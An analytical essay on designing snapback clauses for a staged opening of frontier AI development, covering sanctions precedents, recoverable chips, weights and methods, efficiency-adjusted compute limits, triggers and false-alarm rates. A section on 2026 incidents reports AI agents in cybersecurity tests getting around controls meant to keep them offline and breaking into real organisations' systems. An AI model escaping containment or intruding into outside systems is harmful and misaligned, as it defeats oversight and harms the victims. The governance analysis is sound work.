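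The deadline still has some value as a threat, because each government knows that the other's controls will return if talks fail. A two-month extension keeps more pressure on them than another full year would have. Companies bear much of the cost. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) points out that the rule remains unchanged and would return in January without further action. Exporters therefore have to keep paying for ownership checks they may never need.

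### Who decides when the rule is automatic?

All five arrangements left someone discretion over whether to reimpose restrictions. In Bosnia and the EU, that discretion moved to the official or body that started the process. Bildt never sent the Security Council a report that would have triggered the return of sanctions on Yugoslavia, which the Council could have stopped only with a new resolution. The Commission asked for no fine against Spain, although finance ministers would have needed a qualified majority to block one.

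The Haiti provision had the weakest wording, but sanctions returned in five days because all fifteen members of the Council wanted them back. The Iran clause worked in 2025 for a related reason: the E3 wanted the sanctions and could start the process themselves. A reversed vote can keep a state that wants to complain from being outvoted, but it doesn't help if no state is willing to complain.

Bildt and the Commission were each responsible for a larger project and needed continued cooperation from the governments they were supposed to punish. This gave them a reason for reluctance that a rival state would not have had. An official in that position can easily see a formal report of failure as a threat to the project. The staff of an AI consortium could face the same problem if they had to report a member whose chips or money they relied on. A rival state would be more willing to complain,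 but might do so too readily.

A clause may go unused because the threat of it worked, and the Yugoslav prisoners and Karadžić's resignation give this explanation some support. But the suspects' continued freedom was no secret, and the finance ministers had formally found Spain and Portugal at fault, so in those cases the penalty went unused because someone chose not to impose it.

Fixed dates avoid part of this problem. Bildt could let the matter drift because he had no deadline for acting or explaining himself. The US Treasury had a deadline in April 2024 and let most of the relief end. The Commerce Department had one in November 2026 and postponed its controls at the last minute. A deadline can force a government to decide whether to reimpose restrictions, but it doesn't constrain that decision if the government can extend the relief alone.

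| Case | Who could start the return | What happened by default | Time allowed | Was it used? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti, 1993 | The Security Council, after a report by the Secretary-General | Sanctions stayed suspended | No set time; the return took five days from the report | Yes, after 52 days | The generals stayed until American troops arrived |
| Yugoslavia, 1995–96 | The High Representative or the force commander | After a report, sanctions returned unless the Council stopped them | Five days from the report | No | Prisoners went free and Karadžić left office, but he escaped arrest until 2008 |
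| EU budget rules, 2016 | The Commission, once ministers had found a failure to act | The Commission's recommendation took effect | Twenty days to recommend, ten to reject | The process ran, with fines of zero | Spain and Portugal paid nothing |
| Venezuela, 2023–24 | The US Treasury | The licence expired and sanctions applied again | Six months, then about six weeks to wind up business | Yes, with exceptions for some companies | Machado stayed off the ballot |
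| United States and China, 2025–26 | Each government, for its own controls | Controls returned on a fixed date | One year | Not by late November 2026 | Both governments postponed the return by two months |

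## What can be taken back once AI development has been opened?

Sanctions mainly stop future deliveries. Haiti needed new shipments of oil, and Venezuela's customers needed a valid licence for each cargo they bought. Sanctions do little about what has already arrived. If a country buys tanks while the trade is legal, it keeps them after an arms embargo is restored, although the embargo can cut off spare parts.

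If AI development were opened, governments could later take back only part of what developers received. They could cut off the steady supply of chips and computing time that developers need, but developers could go on using the files, methods and experience they had gained without anyone's help.

Suppose a consortium admits a Brazilian company to frontier work. Over two years the company gets permission for larger training runs, buys chips, and rents more computing power from American cloud providers. It uses the consortium's models over the internet and receives a copy of one model's weights. It reads the consortium's published research and sends forty engineers to work in the consortium's laboratories. Then another developer breaks the rules, and a snapback clause returns everyone outside the consortium to the old limit.

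### What the company would lose and keep

The members could cancel the company's permission for large training runs in a day, since it exists only on paper, and any run under way would have to stop. An Nvidia H100 chip performs very roughly 10^15 useful operations per second during training, so 100,000 of them would take about 116 days to complete a run of 10^27 operations (FLOP). If the order came on day 60, the company would still have a half-trained model, because developers save copies during training, and it might be able to use that model. It would also keep every model it had finished, unless the clause restricted the use of models as well as their training.

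New chips are almost as easy to stop. A handful of companies make the most advanced ones, and Scher and colleagues rely on that concentration to track new chips from the factory. Exporting governments could halt sales within days, though smugglers would get some through and a country with its own factories could make others. But the company's existing chips would keep working for years, so the ban would mainly stop it from adding more.

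Those installed chips are harder to take back because somebody has to find them. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police search for them using supply-chain records, mandatory reports, electricity consumption, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. They would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s' worth of chips outside monitored buildings, an amount that cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP and about 2,000 years to reach 10^27. Inspectors could therefore ignore very small stocks of chips and concentrate on finding large ones.

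If the opening had required the Brazilian company to register its chips and keep them in monitored buildings, inspectors could check within days that it was no longer using them for large training runs. Without those conditions, finding the chips could take months, and inspectors would probably miss some. Remote switches could stop the chips faster if manufacturers had built them in. The members might not want to shut the chips down completely, since the same hardware runs models that hospitals and banks already use. But then inspectors would have to distinguish running an old model from training a new one.

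Rented computing avoids most of this trouble because the cloud provider owns the machines and can close an account in minutes. But all the large providers would have to cooperate, or the company could move its work to one that didn't. The company could also divide a large run among several providers or rent through other companies, so the providers would need to know who their customers were and compare records.

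The consortium could end access to models on its own servers just as quickly, but the company would keep the answers it had already received. It may have used them to train its own model, a technique called distillation. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of the language model it copied, with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the original training compute. Frontier models may not compress as well. A contract can forbid distillation, and the consortium can watch for customers who send millions of suspiciously systematic questions, but ending access would not remove a model the company had already trained.

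Copied weights are the clearest example of what can't be taken back. The members could order the company to delete its copy, and it might obey, but nobody could prove that no other copy existed. If the consortium had published the weights, the order would be pointless. A copied model grows outdated and its owner needs chips to run it, but these limits offer little protection if the model is already dangerous. The owner can also train it further for a particular purpose, usually with a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the original.

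Published methods spread just as easily, and many important ones can be described on a page. The consortium could stop publishing new ones. Scher and colleagues would go further and restrict some AI research, checking compliance partly through interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers. Such restrictions might slow the discovery of new methods, but people would still know the ones already published.

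The consortium could send the forty engineers home the same day, but they would take with them their knowledge of what had worked and, perhaps more usefully, what had failed. Some of that knowledge would be out of date within a year or two. The nearest thing to taking back the rest would be to hire the engineers, much as Western governments paid former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s to do civilian work.

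| What the opening granted | How fast it could end | How much the members could withdraw | What the developer would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission for large training runs | A day | All of it | Finished models and saved copies of unfinished ones |
| New chips | Days | Nearly all, apart from smuggling and domestic production | Chips already delivered |
| Installed chips | Days if registered and monitored, months if not | Most | Any chips that inspectors failed to find |
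| Rented computing | Minutes to days | Nearly all, if every large provider took part | Files it had downloaded |
| Access to models on the consortium's servers | Minutes | All future use | Past answers, and models trained on them |
| Copied weights | No reliable way to end it | Nothing for certain | The whole model |
| Published methods | No way to end it | Only methods not yet published | Everything already published |
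| Trained staff | A day to end their placements | Future training only | What they had learned |

The speeds in the table are rough estimates that assume the developer's own government helps. If Brazil refused to let inspectors in, the chips already installed there would be much harder to control, though other countries could still stop selling it new ones.

The order in which members open up AI development affects how much they could take back. If they granted access to hosted models and rented computing first and released model weights last, restoring exclusivity in the early years would recover most of what they had given. But a developer would then depend entirely on services that others could switch off, which would make the opening worth less to it.

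### Why the old limit would no longer do the same job

Permission for large training runs is the easiest thing to withdraw, but as methods improve, the old compute limit would have to be lower to have the same effect. Suppose that before the opening only the consortium could train models above 10^27 FLOP, the limit in MacAskill's draft treaty. If the members opened the field for two years and then restored that limit, better methods would let others train more capable models under it than they could before the opening.

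If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the same amount of computing would achieve nine times as much after two years. The limit would then have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP to hold outsiders to their old level. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, the gain would be 36 times, and the limit would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-4 took to train.

The rate of three comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covered models from 2012 to 2023 and only the first and largest stage of training. The rate of six is the central estimate of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, which let them compare models that no one had put through the same tests. They assumed that a model's score C depends on its training compute F in this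 way:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much extra computing helps, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, the researchers used three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta used the same methods and data to train models of different sizes, so differences in score should come from computing alone. The average k was 0.168. Among the highest-scoring models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

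That number is very uncertain. The two older Llama families imply gains of about fourfold and fivefold a year, while Llama 3.1 implies about twentyfold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but have found no reason to exclude it. Their full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold a year. When they looked at the models with the best methods for their size, instead of those with the highest scores, they got ninefold a year, with a range of threefold to fortyfold.

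*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a higher estimate. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, and measures how quickly the smallest training run that could match a given capability shrank between 2023 and 2025. The median across capability levels was a 16-fold reduction a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The author expects about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 per cent chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

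The difference is probably partly because MIRI's estimate is about catching up, and matching what another developer has done takes fewer resources than doing it first. The higher figure is more relevant to a snapback clause because the members would mainly worry about outsiders reaching a level that the consortium had reached earlier.

Epoch AI's newsletter on the subject gives a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. Its author admits that the guess might be different on another day.

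| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source of the estimate | Gain over two years | New limit equivalent to the old 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Low end of Ho and colleagues | None | 10^27 |
| 3 times | The 2024 study, as given by MIRI | 9 times | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 6 times | Central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 36 times | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| 10 times | Best guess of Epoch AI | 100 times | 10^25 |
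| 20 times | Expectation of MIRI | 400 times | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| 50 times | High end of Ho and colleagues | 2,500 times | 4 × 10^23 |

The estimates differ by a factor of 2,500, so negotiators could hardly write the adjusted limit into a treaty in advance, but they could agree on how to measure it. For example, the consortium could train a small reference model each year with the newest methods it knew of, and record how much less computing the model needed to reach a fixed score. This would leave less to argue about, but it would miss any improvements developers kept secret, and a small model might not show how much the methods help a large one.

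Lowering the limit would forbid training runs that had been legal even during the exclusive phase. A company that trained a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP before the opening could not use that much compute again after the return to exclusivity. The members would see this as the same restriction on capability as before, but the company and its government would probably see it as a new one.

A lower limit is also harder to police. A secret project with 10,000 H100s, which would cost roughly $300 million at 2025 prices, would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP but about a month to reach 2.8 × 10^25. Inspectors who had looked only for enormous data centres would have to find much smaller ones quickly.

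### What India kept when Canada cut it off

Nuclear exporters have already tried to take back a dangerous technology after sharing it. In 1955 Canada agreed to build a research reactor for India, later called CIRUS, and India promised to use it only for peaceful purposes (Cirincione 2006, *Oh Canada!*). Canada supplied half of the first fuel, and the United States supplied the rest and the reactor's heavy water. Canada also gave India designs for its CANDU power reactors under two further agreements.

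The agreement included only minimal safeguards and left India plenty of room to make plutonium for explosives from the spent fuel, according to the National Security Archive. India insisted that the "peaceful purposes" it had promised could include explosions. In May 1974 it set off a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS and called it a peaceful explosion.

Canada suspended nuclear cooperation at once, then spent two years trying to persuade India to accept stricter safeguards. When the talks failed, it formally ended the relationship in May 1976. This account comes from Martin's *Canadian Nuclear Cooperation with India & Pakistan*, written for a campaign group that opposed nuclear exports. A Canadian minister gave parliament a similar account in 1998, reproduced on openparliament.ca.

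The cut-off stopped Canadian fuel, parts and engineering help, but India kept CIRUS and ran it until 2010, thirty-six years after the test. It also kept its first large Canadian-built power reactor. According to Wisconsin Project's *India Nuclear Milestones*, that reactor began operating in Rajasthan in 1973 and served as the model for later reactors that international inspectors could not visit. A second reactor at the site started up in 1981. India had founded its own nuclear fuel complex in 1968 and its own heavy-water organisation in 1969, so it was already preparing to do without foreign suppliers.

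India now has 24 power reactors, most of them Indian-designed heavy-water models, according to the World Nuclear Association's *India*. The newest produce 700 megawatts each, compared with 100 from the Canadian-built reactor of 1973. India also openly tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

The cut-off still did some damage. The Carnegie Endowment notes that defenders of India's nuclear establishment usually blame decades of Western sanctions for its missed targets, while critics point to its long record of overpromising. Martin claims that India would probably have had to close the two Rajasthan reactors without Canadian cooperation, which suggests that some help had resumed, though his group had a motive to exaggerate Canada's importance. But India clearly still needs imports. Fifty-one years after the test, it agreed to buy Canadian uranium again, as The Tribune's *India, Canada ink $2.6 bn uranium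 supply pact* reported.

Canada could withhold fuel and help, which probably slowed India down, but it couldn't recover the reactor or the design. An AI consortium would be in a similar position with chips and methods. It would be worse off with model weights, because anyone with the right hardware can copy a model in hours, whereas India needed years of construction to turn Canadian drawings into new reactors.

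After the Indian test showed the weakness of relying on moral persuasion, as Brian Mazer of the University of Windsor put it, suppliers began to insist on stricter terms. Canada's cabinet set a new policy in 1974 and 1976, officials later told the House of Commons. In 1978 the United States passed a law requiring most new nuclear cooperation agreements to include a right of return. If the other country explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, the United States can demand back the material and equipment it supplied. It can also demand any plutonium the country made with them, a right Canada had lacked with CIRUS.

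A right of return is a kind of snapback clause for physical objects, but it is far from automatic, because the supplier has to demand the goods and the other country has to hand them over. A reactor that has run for twenty years is radioactive and hard to ship home. The agreement the United States and India negotiated in 2007 includes the right, but requires consultations first and compensation afterwards. The United States appears never to have used a right of return against any country.

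Another rule from the same period dealt with knowledge. Under guidelines that the main nuclear exporters published in 1978, a country that imported technology for enriching uranium, reprocessing spent fuel or making heavy water had to accept inspections at any plant of the same type it built during an agreed period. The exporters could not take the knowledge back, so they attached conditions to what the importer might build with it. An AI consortium could similarly license its weights on the condition that any model trained from them, or from the original model's answers, would be subject to the consortium's rules. But inspectors would have more trouble proving where a model came from than recognising a reactor's design, because a distilled model bears no obvious resemblance to the original.

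### Would a partial reversal be enough?

A defender of the clause could accept all this and reply that the members don't need to take everything back. They may be able to tolerate the models and methods already in circulation. They fear the next generation of models, which still takes large amounts of computing to build, and governments can withhold that computing.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the most valuable new methods help large training runs far more than small ones. In a tiny run of 10^15 FLOP, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM. In a run thirty times larger, it was 26 times as efficient. If this pattern continued up to 10^23 FLOP, all the improvements since the LSTM would together increase efficiency by a factor of more than 20,000. A developer limited to small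 runs would miss most of that gain.

If gains grow with scale, the restored limit would not have to fall quite as far as the calculation above suggests, because the new methods would help less in a run of 10^26 FLOP than in one of 10^27. Ho and colleagues assumed the same gain at every scale because they had too little data to test for a difference.

Computing limits might also slow the discovery of new methods. A survey by researchers at the University of Chicago, described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, found that the largest past advances had needed large amounts of computing to develop and test. In discussing AI systems that do AI research, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better methods help only developers with enough computing to use them. Even a sudden leap in methods would then not greatly increase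 capability until someone had assembled the computing.

However, the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used at most 10^18 FLOP, so the figure for 10^23 extends the trend by five orders of magnitude, an extrapolation Epoch AI's newsletter calls heroic. Models had also improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and according to the newsletter, better data is a more likely explanation than methods that work only at scale. Better data would help small developers too. Finke likewise expects AI to keep improving under a compute limit, because data and algorithms would too.

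Open-weight models offer a more direct test, since nobody can take them back once they are released. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the open model that scored highest on its index of general capability and looked for the last date on which no closed model had been significantly better. When Epoch required the open model to score strictly higher than the closed model it was matching, the estimated gap grew to six months.

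The true gap may be longer than four months. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public tests. The index also leaves out some of the most capable models, which leading laboratories have held back. *How far behind are open models* argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026.

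Suppose open models trail closed ones by about six months, and a closed model causes a serious incident on the day of its release. If the clause works as quickly as the Iran snapback, which could take 65 days from the first complaint, the members could restore the limits about four months before open models caught up. If they took a year to discover the danger and agree on it, anyone could already have downloaded an open model of similar ability, and restoring the limits would not remove those copies.

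Open developers have also kept up with relatively little computing. According to Epoch's data, the Chinese company Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, an open model released in January 2026. It scored 148 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150 with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about eleven times as much. The comparison is rough because the figure for GPT-5 is speculative and the margins of error on the two scores overlap. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model from April 2026, took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the lowered limit of 2.8 × 10^25, so neither limit in the worked example would have stopped anyone from training it.

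This weakens the claim that computing limits alone would hold outsiders back, but doesn't refute it. Open developers have been following leading companies that used far more computing to advance the frontier. They could read some of the leaders' research and may have trained on answers from the leaders' models. If the consortium stopped publishing and closed its servers to outsiders, catching up would probably take longer. If other developers could no longer do very large training runs, there would also be fewer new models to copy. The four-month estimate comes from a market without these restrictions.

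A partial reversal could therefore work against a danger that appears only in models more capable than the open models available at the time. The members could keep most outsiders from reaching that level for a while, though how long would depend on how quickly methods improved. A partial reversal would do much less about a danger that open models already posed or would pose within a few months. The members could improve their chances by forbidding licensed developers to publish the weights of any model trained above the old limit. But this would deny universities and small companies one of the main attractions of an opening, the chance to study and adapt the strongest models themselves.

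## What should trigger a return to exclusivity, and who should decide?

Either a violation or an incident could trigger a return to exclusivity. A violation is a breach of the agreement by an identified party, such as a company secretly training a model above its permitted limit. An incident is a dangerous event, whether or not anyone broke a rule.

Aviation regulators can ground a single airline if it skips maintenance. They can also ground every plane of one type, as they did in March 2019, within days of the second fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in five months. That grounding included the planes of airlines that had done nothing wrong.

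Only a violation could trigger the Iran clause. Even a serious radiation leak at Natanz would not have been "significant non-performance" if Iran had kept its promises. An AI agreement probably also needs a trigger for incidents, because a developer can follow every rule and still build something it can't control.

The kind of trigger should affect who loses access. If one licensed company cheats, the members can withdraw only that company's licence. Closing the whole field makes sense mainly if the breach shows that inspectors would have missed cheating by the others too. An accident is more likely to justify stopping everyone, because other developers probably use similar methods and could soon have the same accident.

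### Possible wordings and the evidence they need

The narrowest wording for a violation is based on computing power: *a party has carried out or allowed a training run above its permitted limit*. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model treaty linked to MIRI, has a similar rule that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP.

To prove such a breach, inspectors have to connect a training run to particular chips and the chips to a party. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to do this. Inspectors count the chips in each data centre, and the operator keeps a register of what the chips were used for. Inspectors then check the register by repeating some of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. If the unexplained chip-hours are too few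 for a forbidden run, the operator is cleared.

Suppose a data centre has 20,000 H100 chips, which provide 14.4 million chip-hours a month. If inspectors account for 95 per cent of them, 720,000 hours are left unexplained each month. At about 10^15 operations per second per chip, those hours are enough for 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is well over the draft treaty's limit, so the inspectors could not rule out a breach. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, hiding a forbidden run in the unexplained hours would take more than three years.

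Scher and Thiergart warn that most of the methods they cover need years of research before anyone can use them, and that a cheat could spread one training run across many smaller data centres. Whistleblowers and staff interviews are available now, and they expect both to work well. An engineer can tell inspectors directly when a model was trained, which can save them a lot of calculation.

Two other definitions of a violation would cover conduct unrelated to the size of a training run. One is *a developer has tested a dangerous model without the agreed containment*, which inspectors could check against the test's settings and logs. The other is *a developer has failed to report a serious incident within five days of discovering it*. To prove this second violation, inspectors would need dated internal records or a witness who knew when the developer found out.

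A snapback clause triggered by AI incidents has to distinguish serious incidents from ordinary ones. Finke notes that one public database counted 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. If any incident could trigger the clause, the field would stay closed permanently.

The members could set a threshold of harm, for example *an AI system has caused at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage*. Courts and insurers already know how to estimate damage, but it can take them months. Finke adds that it may be unclear whether to attribute an incident to the AI system or to its user, owner or manufacturer. Under a no-fault clause, nobody would have to divide the blame among those people, but somebody would still have to show that the AI system played a large part in the incident.

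A trigger based on behaviour could work sooner. A broad version is *an AI system has entered an outside computer system without permission*. A narrower one is *an AI system has defeated the measures meant to contain it and entered an outside computer system*. Both depend on records of what the model did, which the developer usually holds.

The draft treaty is even looser. Its agency can pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring indicates "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". This standard may be good enough for pausing one run while experts examine it, but it would be a poor basis for closing the field, because a government that opposed the closure could always dispute that the findings were worrisome.

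### Four cases from 2026

These wordings can be tested against actual events, because several AI agents broke into real computer systems in 2026. An agent here is an AI model that can carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser.

The most serious case began in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the models were running with reduced safeguards and got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. The models found exposed credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

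That disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found Claude models had broken into three organisations since April. In the tests, Claude was asked to break into fictional companies and told that it had no internet access. But the connection was open because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other. In the worst case, a real company had the same name as the fictional target, and Claude reached a database holding several hundred rows of the real company's data.

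In May, Google's Gemini broke into three companies during tests run by Irregular, through an internet connection that should not have been there. It guessed passwords in one case and used credentials it had found online in the other two. The model stopped each time it identified the company as real. Google confirmed this on 18 September, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026).

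The Australian case began with OpenAI asking an agent to research medical spending, not with a hacking exercise. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and read some non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records.

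| Case | Event | Developer found out | Disclosure | Delay from event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 21 July, to the public | 8 to 10 days |
| Claude at three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July, to the public | 91 to 120 days for the earliest |
| Gemini at three companies | May | Late July | 18 September, to the public | 110 to 140 days |
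| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September, to the Australian government | 84 days |

The 84-day figure in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* mixes American and Australian dates. The delay was 83 days if both dates are taken from the same country's calendar.

In all four cases, most of the delay passed before the developer knew that anything had happened. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the models' intrusions. Anthropic told them within three days of finding out.

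OpenAI was much slower with Medicare. It had an internal record of the breach by 12 August but took another four weeks to write to the Australians, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It sent the message to a public inbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day, and they saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of it on 19 September.

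Under a snapback clause modelled on Iran's, the thirty-day countdown would have started only when a government gave notice. If Australia had given notice on 19 September, the countdown would have ended on 19 October, four months after the breach. If it had first gone through the 35-day dispute procedure, the restrictions would have returned more than five months after the breach, by which time open models could nearly have caught up.

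Finding out about a problem sooner would help more than shortening the thirty days. The draft treaty gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. These deadlines are sensible, but like the thirty days, they begin only when somebody complains.

### Which cases would have counted?

Suppose that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all been licensed developers under a staged opening. The wordings would have given very different results.

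| Wording | Hugging Face | Claude | Gemini | Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation: training run above the limit | No | No | No | No |
| Violation: test without agreed containment | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Violation: no report within five days of discovery | No | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Incident: 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | No | No | No | No |
| Incident: entered an outside system without permission | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
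| Incident: defeated its containment and entered an outside system | Yes | No | No | No |

A compute limit would have missed all four, because nobody has suggested that any of them involved an illegally large training run. The harm threshold would have missed them too. A clause with only those two triggers would not have taken effect despite a year of break-ins, and would probably have done so only after a catastrophe.

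The broad access wording has the opposite fault, since any of these events would have closed the field. Sabin reports that Irregular's tests had also led to breaches by models from OpenAI and Meta. One contractor's faulty set-up could therefore have shut down every licensed developer, even though the obvious remedy was to disconnect the test machines from the internet.

The narrow wording covers the Hugging Face case, which seems right. If models can break out of an isolated environment at one company, the others have reason to doubt their own environments. But this wording also rewards carelessness, because a developer that leaves the connection open has no containment for its model to defeat. It also would not have covered the case in which Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers. The members would therefore need the containment rule as well, so that a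 careless developer would at least face a violation complaint.

The reporting rule would have treated the companies differently based on how they acted after the event. Anthropic told the victims within days of discovering the breach, as did OpenAI in the Hugging Face case, but OpenAI clearly missed the deadline with Medicare. Google is harder to judge because the published accounts don't say when it told the three companies and the federal authorities.

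Whatever the members choose, the wording should describe what the model did, not why. Google said the Gemini incidents caused no damage and were not misalignment, meaning the model had not acted against its developer's intentions in the way safety researchers fear (Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026)). Anthropic called its own cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Both may be right, but if the clause required misalignment, every developer would have a ready defence, and the members could spend months arguing about why a model acted as it did.

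### Why half the alarms could be false

Some evidence will be wrong. As an invented example, suppose inspectors carry out 2,000 checks on developers, and the developer is breaking the rules in 5 per cent of them. The inspectors' test is rather good, catching 90 per cent of violators and wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the innocent.

The test flags 90 of the 100 violators and 95 of the 1,900 innocent developers, so slightly more than half of its 185 flags are wrong. It wrongly flags only 5 per cent of innocent developers, but they outnumber violators 19 to 1. If 1 per cent of developers were cheating instead of 5 per cent, about 85 per cent of the flags would be wrong.

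The members could require a second, independent test before acting. It would flag 81 of the 90 violators caught by the first test and only about 5 of the 95 innocent developers, so a developer that failed both tests would be guilty about 94 per cent of the time. But 19 of the 100 violators would escape, compared with 10 under a single test. If a secret project could endanger millions of people, missing almost a fifth of violators may be worse than annoying some innocent developers.

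The second test helps this much only if its errors have different causes from those of the first. Suppose that both tests use the same electricity records, and that half of the innocent developers who fail the first also fail the second. Then about 48 innocent developers would remain under suspicion, and only 63 per cent of the developers who failed both tests would be guilty. A mismatch in the chip register and a report from an engineer would make a better pair, because an error in the register would not cause an engineer to make a false report.

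With an incident trigger, a false alarm usually comes from misjudging what a real incident shows. Nobody disputed for long that the four break-ins had happened, but people disagreed about how much the break-ins revealed about the models. Repeating an electricity measurement can't settle that disagreement.

### One member, two members or a technical body

The Iran clause let any one participant trigger a snapback, so a single participant's mistake could be enough. Suppose five participants each have an independent 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 per cent. If two must agree, the chance of a false trigger falls to about 2 per cent.

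A higher bar would also leave more real breaches unanswered. Suppose each member would complain about only 60 per cent of real breaches, because some would lack evidence and others would be protecting an ally.

| Members needed | Chance of a false trigger in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years | Chance of acting on a real breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 23% | 92% | 99% |
| Two of five | 2% | 20% | 91% |
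| Three of five | 0.1% | 1% | 68% |

On these numbers, requiring two of the five members is the best rule for a lasting closure. Requiring only one would almost guarantee a mistaken closure within a decade, and requiring three would leave about a third of real breaches unanswered.

The calculation assumes that members decide independently, but close allies don't. France, Germany and the United Kingdom complained about Iran in a single joint letter in 2025, so their complaint was closer to one opinion than three. An AI agreement could require that the two complaining members come from different alliances, or that each base its complaint on evidence the other did not supply. The first condition would be hard to meet if the founders were all American allies, as in MacAskill's draft treaty.

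Companies' home governments would also be slow to complain. All four test cases involved American developers, so a violation complaint would in practice have been a complaint against the United States. Australia had its own grievance over Medicare and might have acted alone, but it could have had difficulty finding a second government willing to join it.

A technical body would know more than most governments and would have less to gain. But members might not accept its judgment. Finke points out that a government and a council of experts could weigh the risks differently, with one more worried about mass unemployment and the other about rogue AI, or could differ in how cautious they are. States that foresee such disagreements may refuse to sign. And if the body needs the offender's cooperation for its other work, it may be too reluctant to act, as Bildt was in Bosnia.

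The draft treaty splits the decision between the head of its agency and a council of fifteen governments. The agency head can tighten the compute limit at once if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The council includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, but none of them has a veto. It seeks consensus for 24 hours, then decides by a majority of those voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could confirm the change.

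A fixed threshold would leave even less discretion. If the registered chips in one country recorded 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP on a single run and the limit was 10^26, there would be little to discuss. Thresholds suit computing because machines can count it, although developers would learn to stop just below the limit. They are a poor fit for accidents, because it would take months to establish whether an attack on a power grid had cost $900 million or $1.1 billion, and the model would be equally dangerous either way.

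The two triggers therefore need different procedures, but both could begin with a short provisional halt. One member, or the head of the technical body, could stop all new training runs above the old limit for thirty days. Developers would keep their chips and finished models, and could later resume an interrupted run from a saved copy. With a 23 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, honest developers would lose an average of about seven days a year to thirty-day halts. That loss is tolerable for a rule that would catch 99 per cent of real breaches.

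If nothing has confirmed the alarm by the thirty-first day, the halt should lapse, as the emergency changes in the draft treaty do, and no member should be able to start another halt on the same evidence. If two members have confirmed a violation from independent evidence, the restrictions should stay in place unless the members vote to lift them, so that the offender's allies can't end them by waiting out the month.

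### Members that profit from closing the field

The consortium would have a commercial reason to raise false alarms. With its competitors shut out of frontier work, it could charge more for its models and hire their best engineers. Finke warns that an actor might spend resources to keep restrictions in place even after safe development became possible. The false-alarm calculation leaves out this incentive because it assumes members are honest but sometimes wrong.

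A thirty-day halt limits what a dishonest member could gain. Customers would keep using the competitors' existing models, and few would change suppliers over a month's delay in training the next one. A closure lasting years would benefit such a member far more, which is another reason to require two members and better evidence for it. The rules could also require the consortium to compensate developers for any halt that a review found unjustified.

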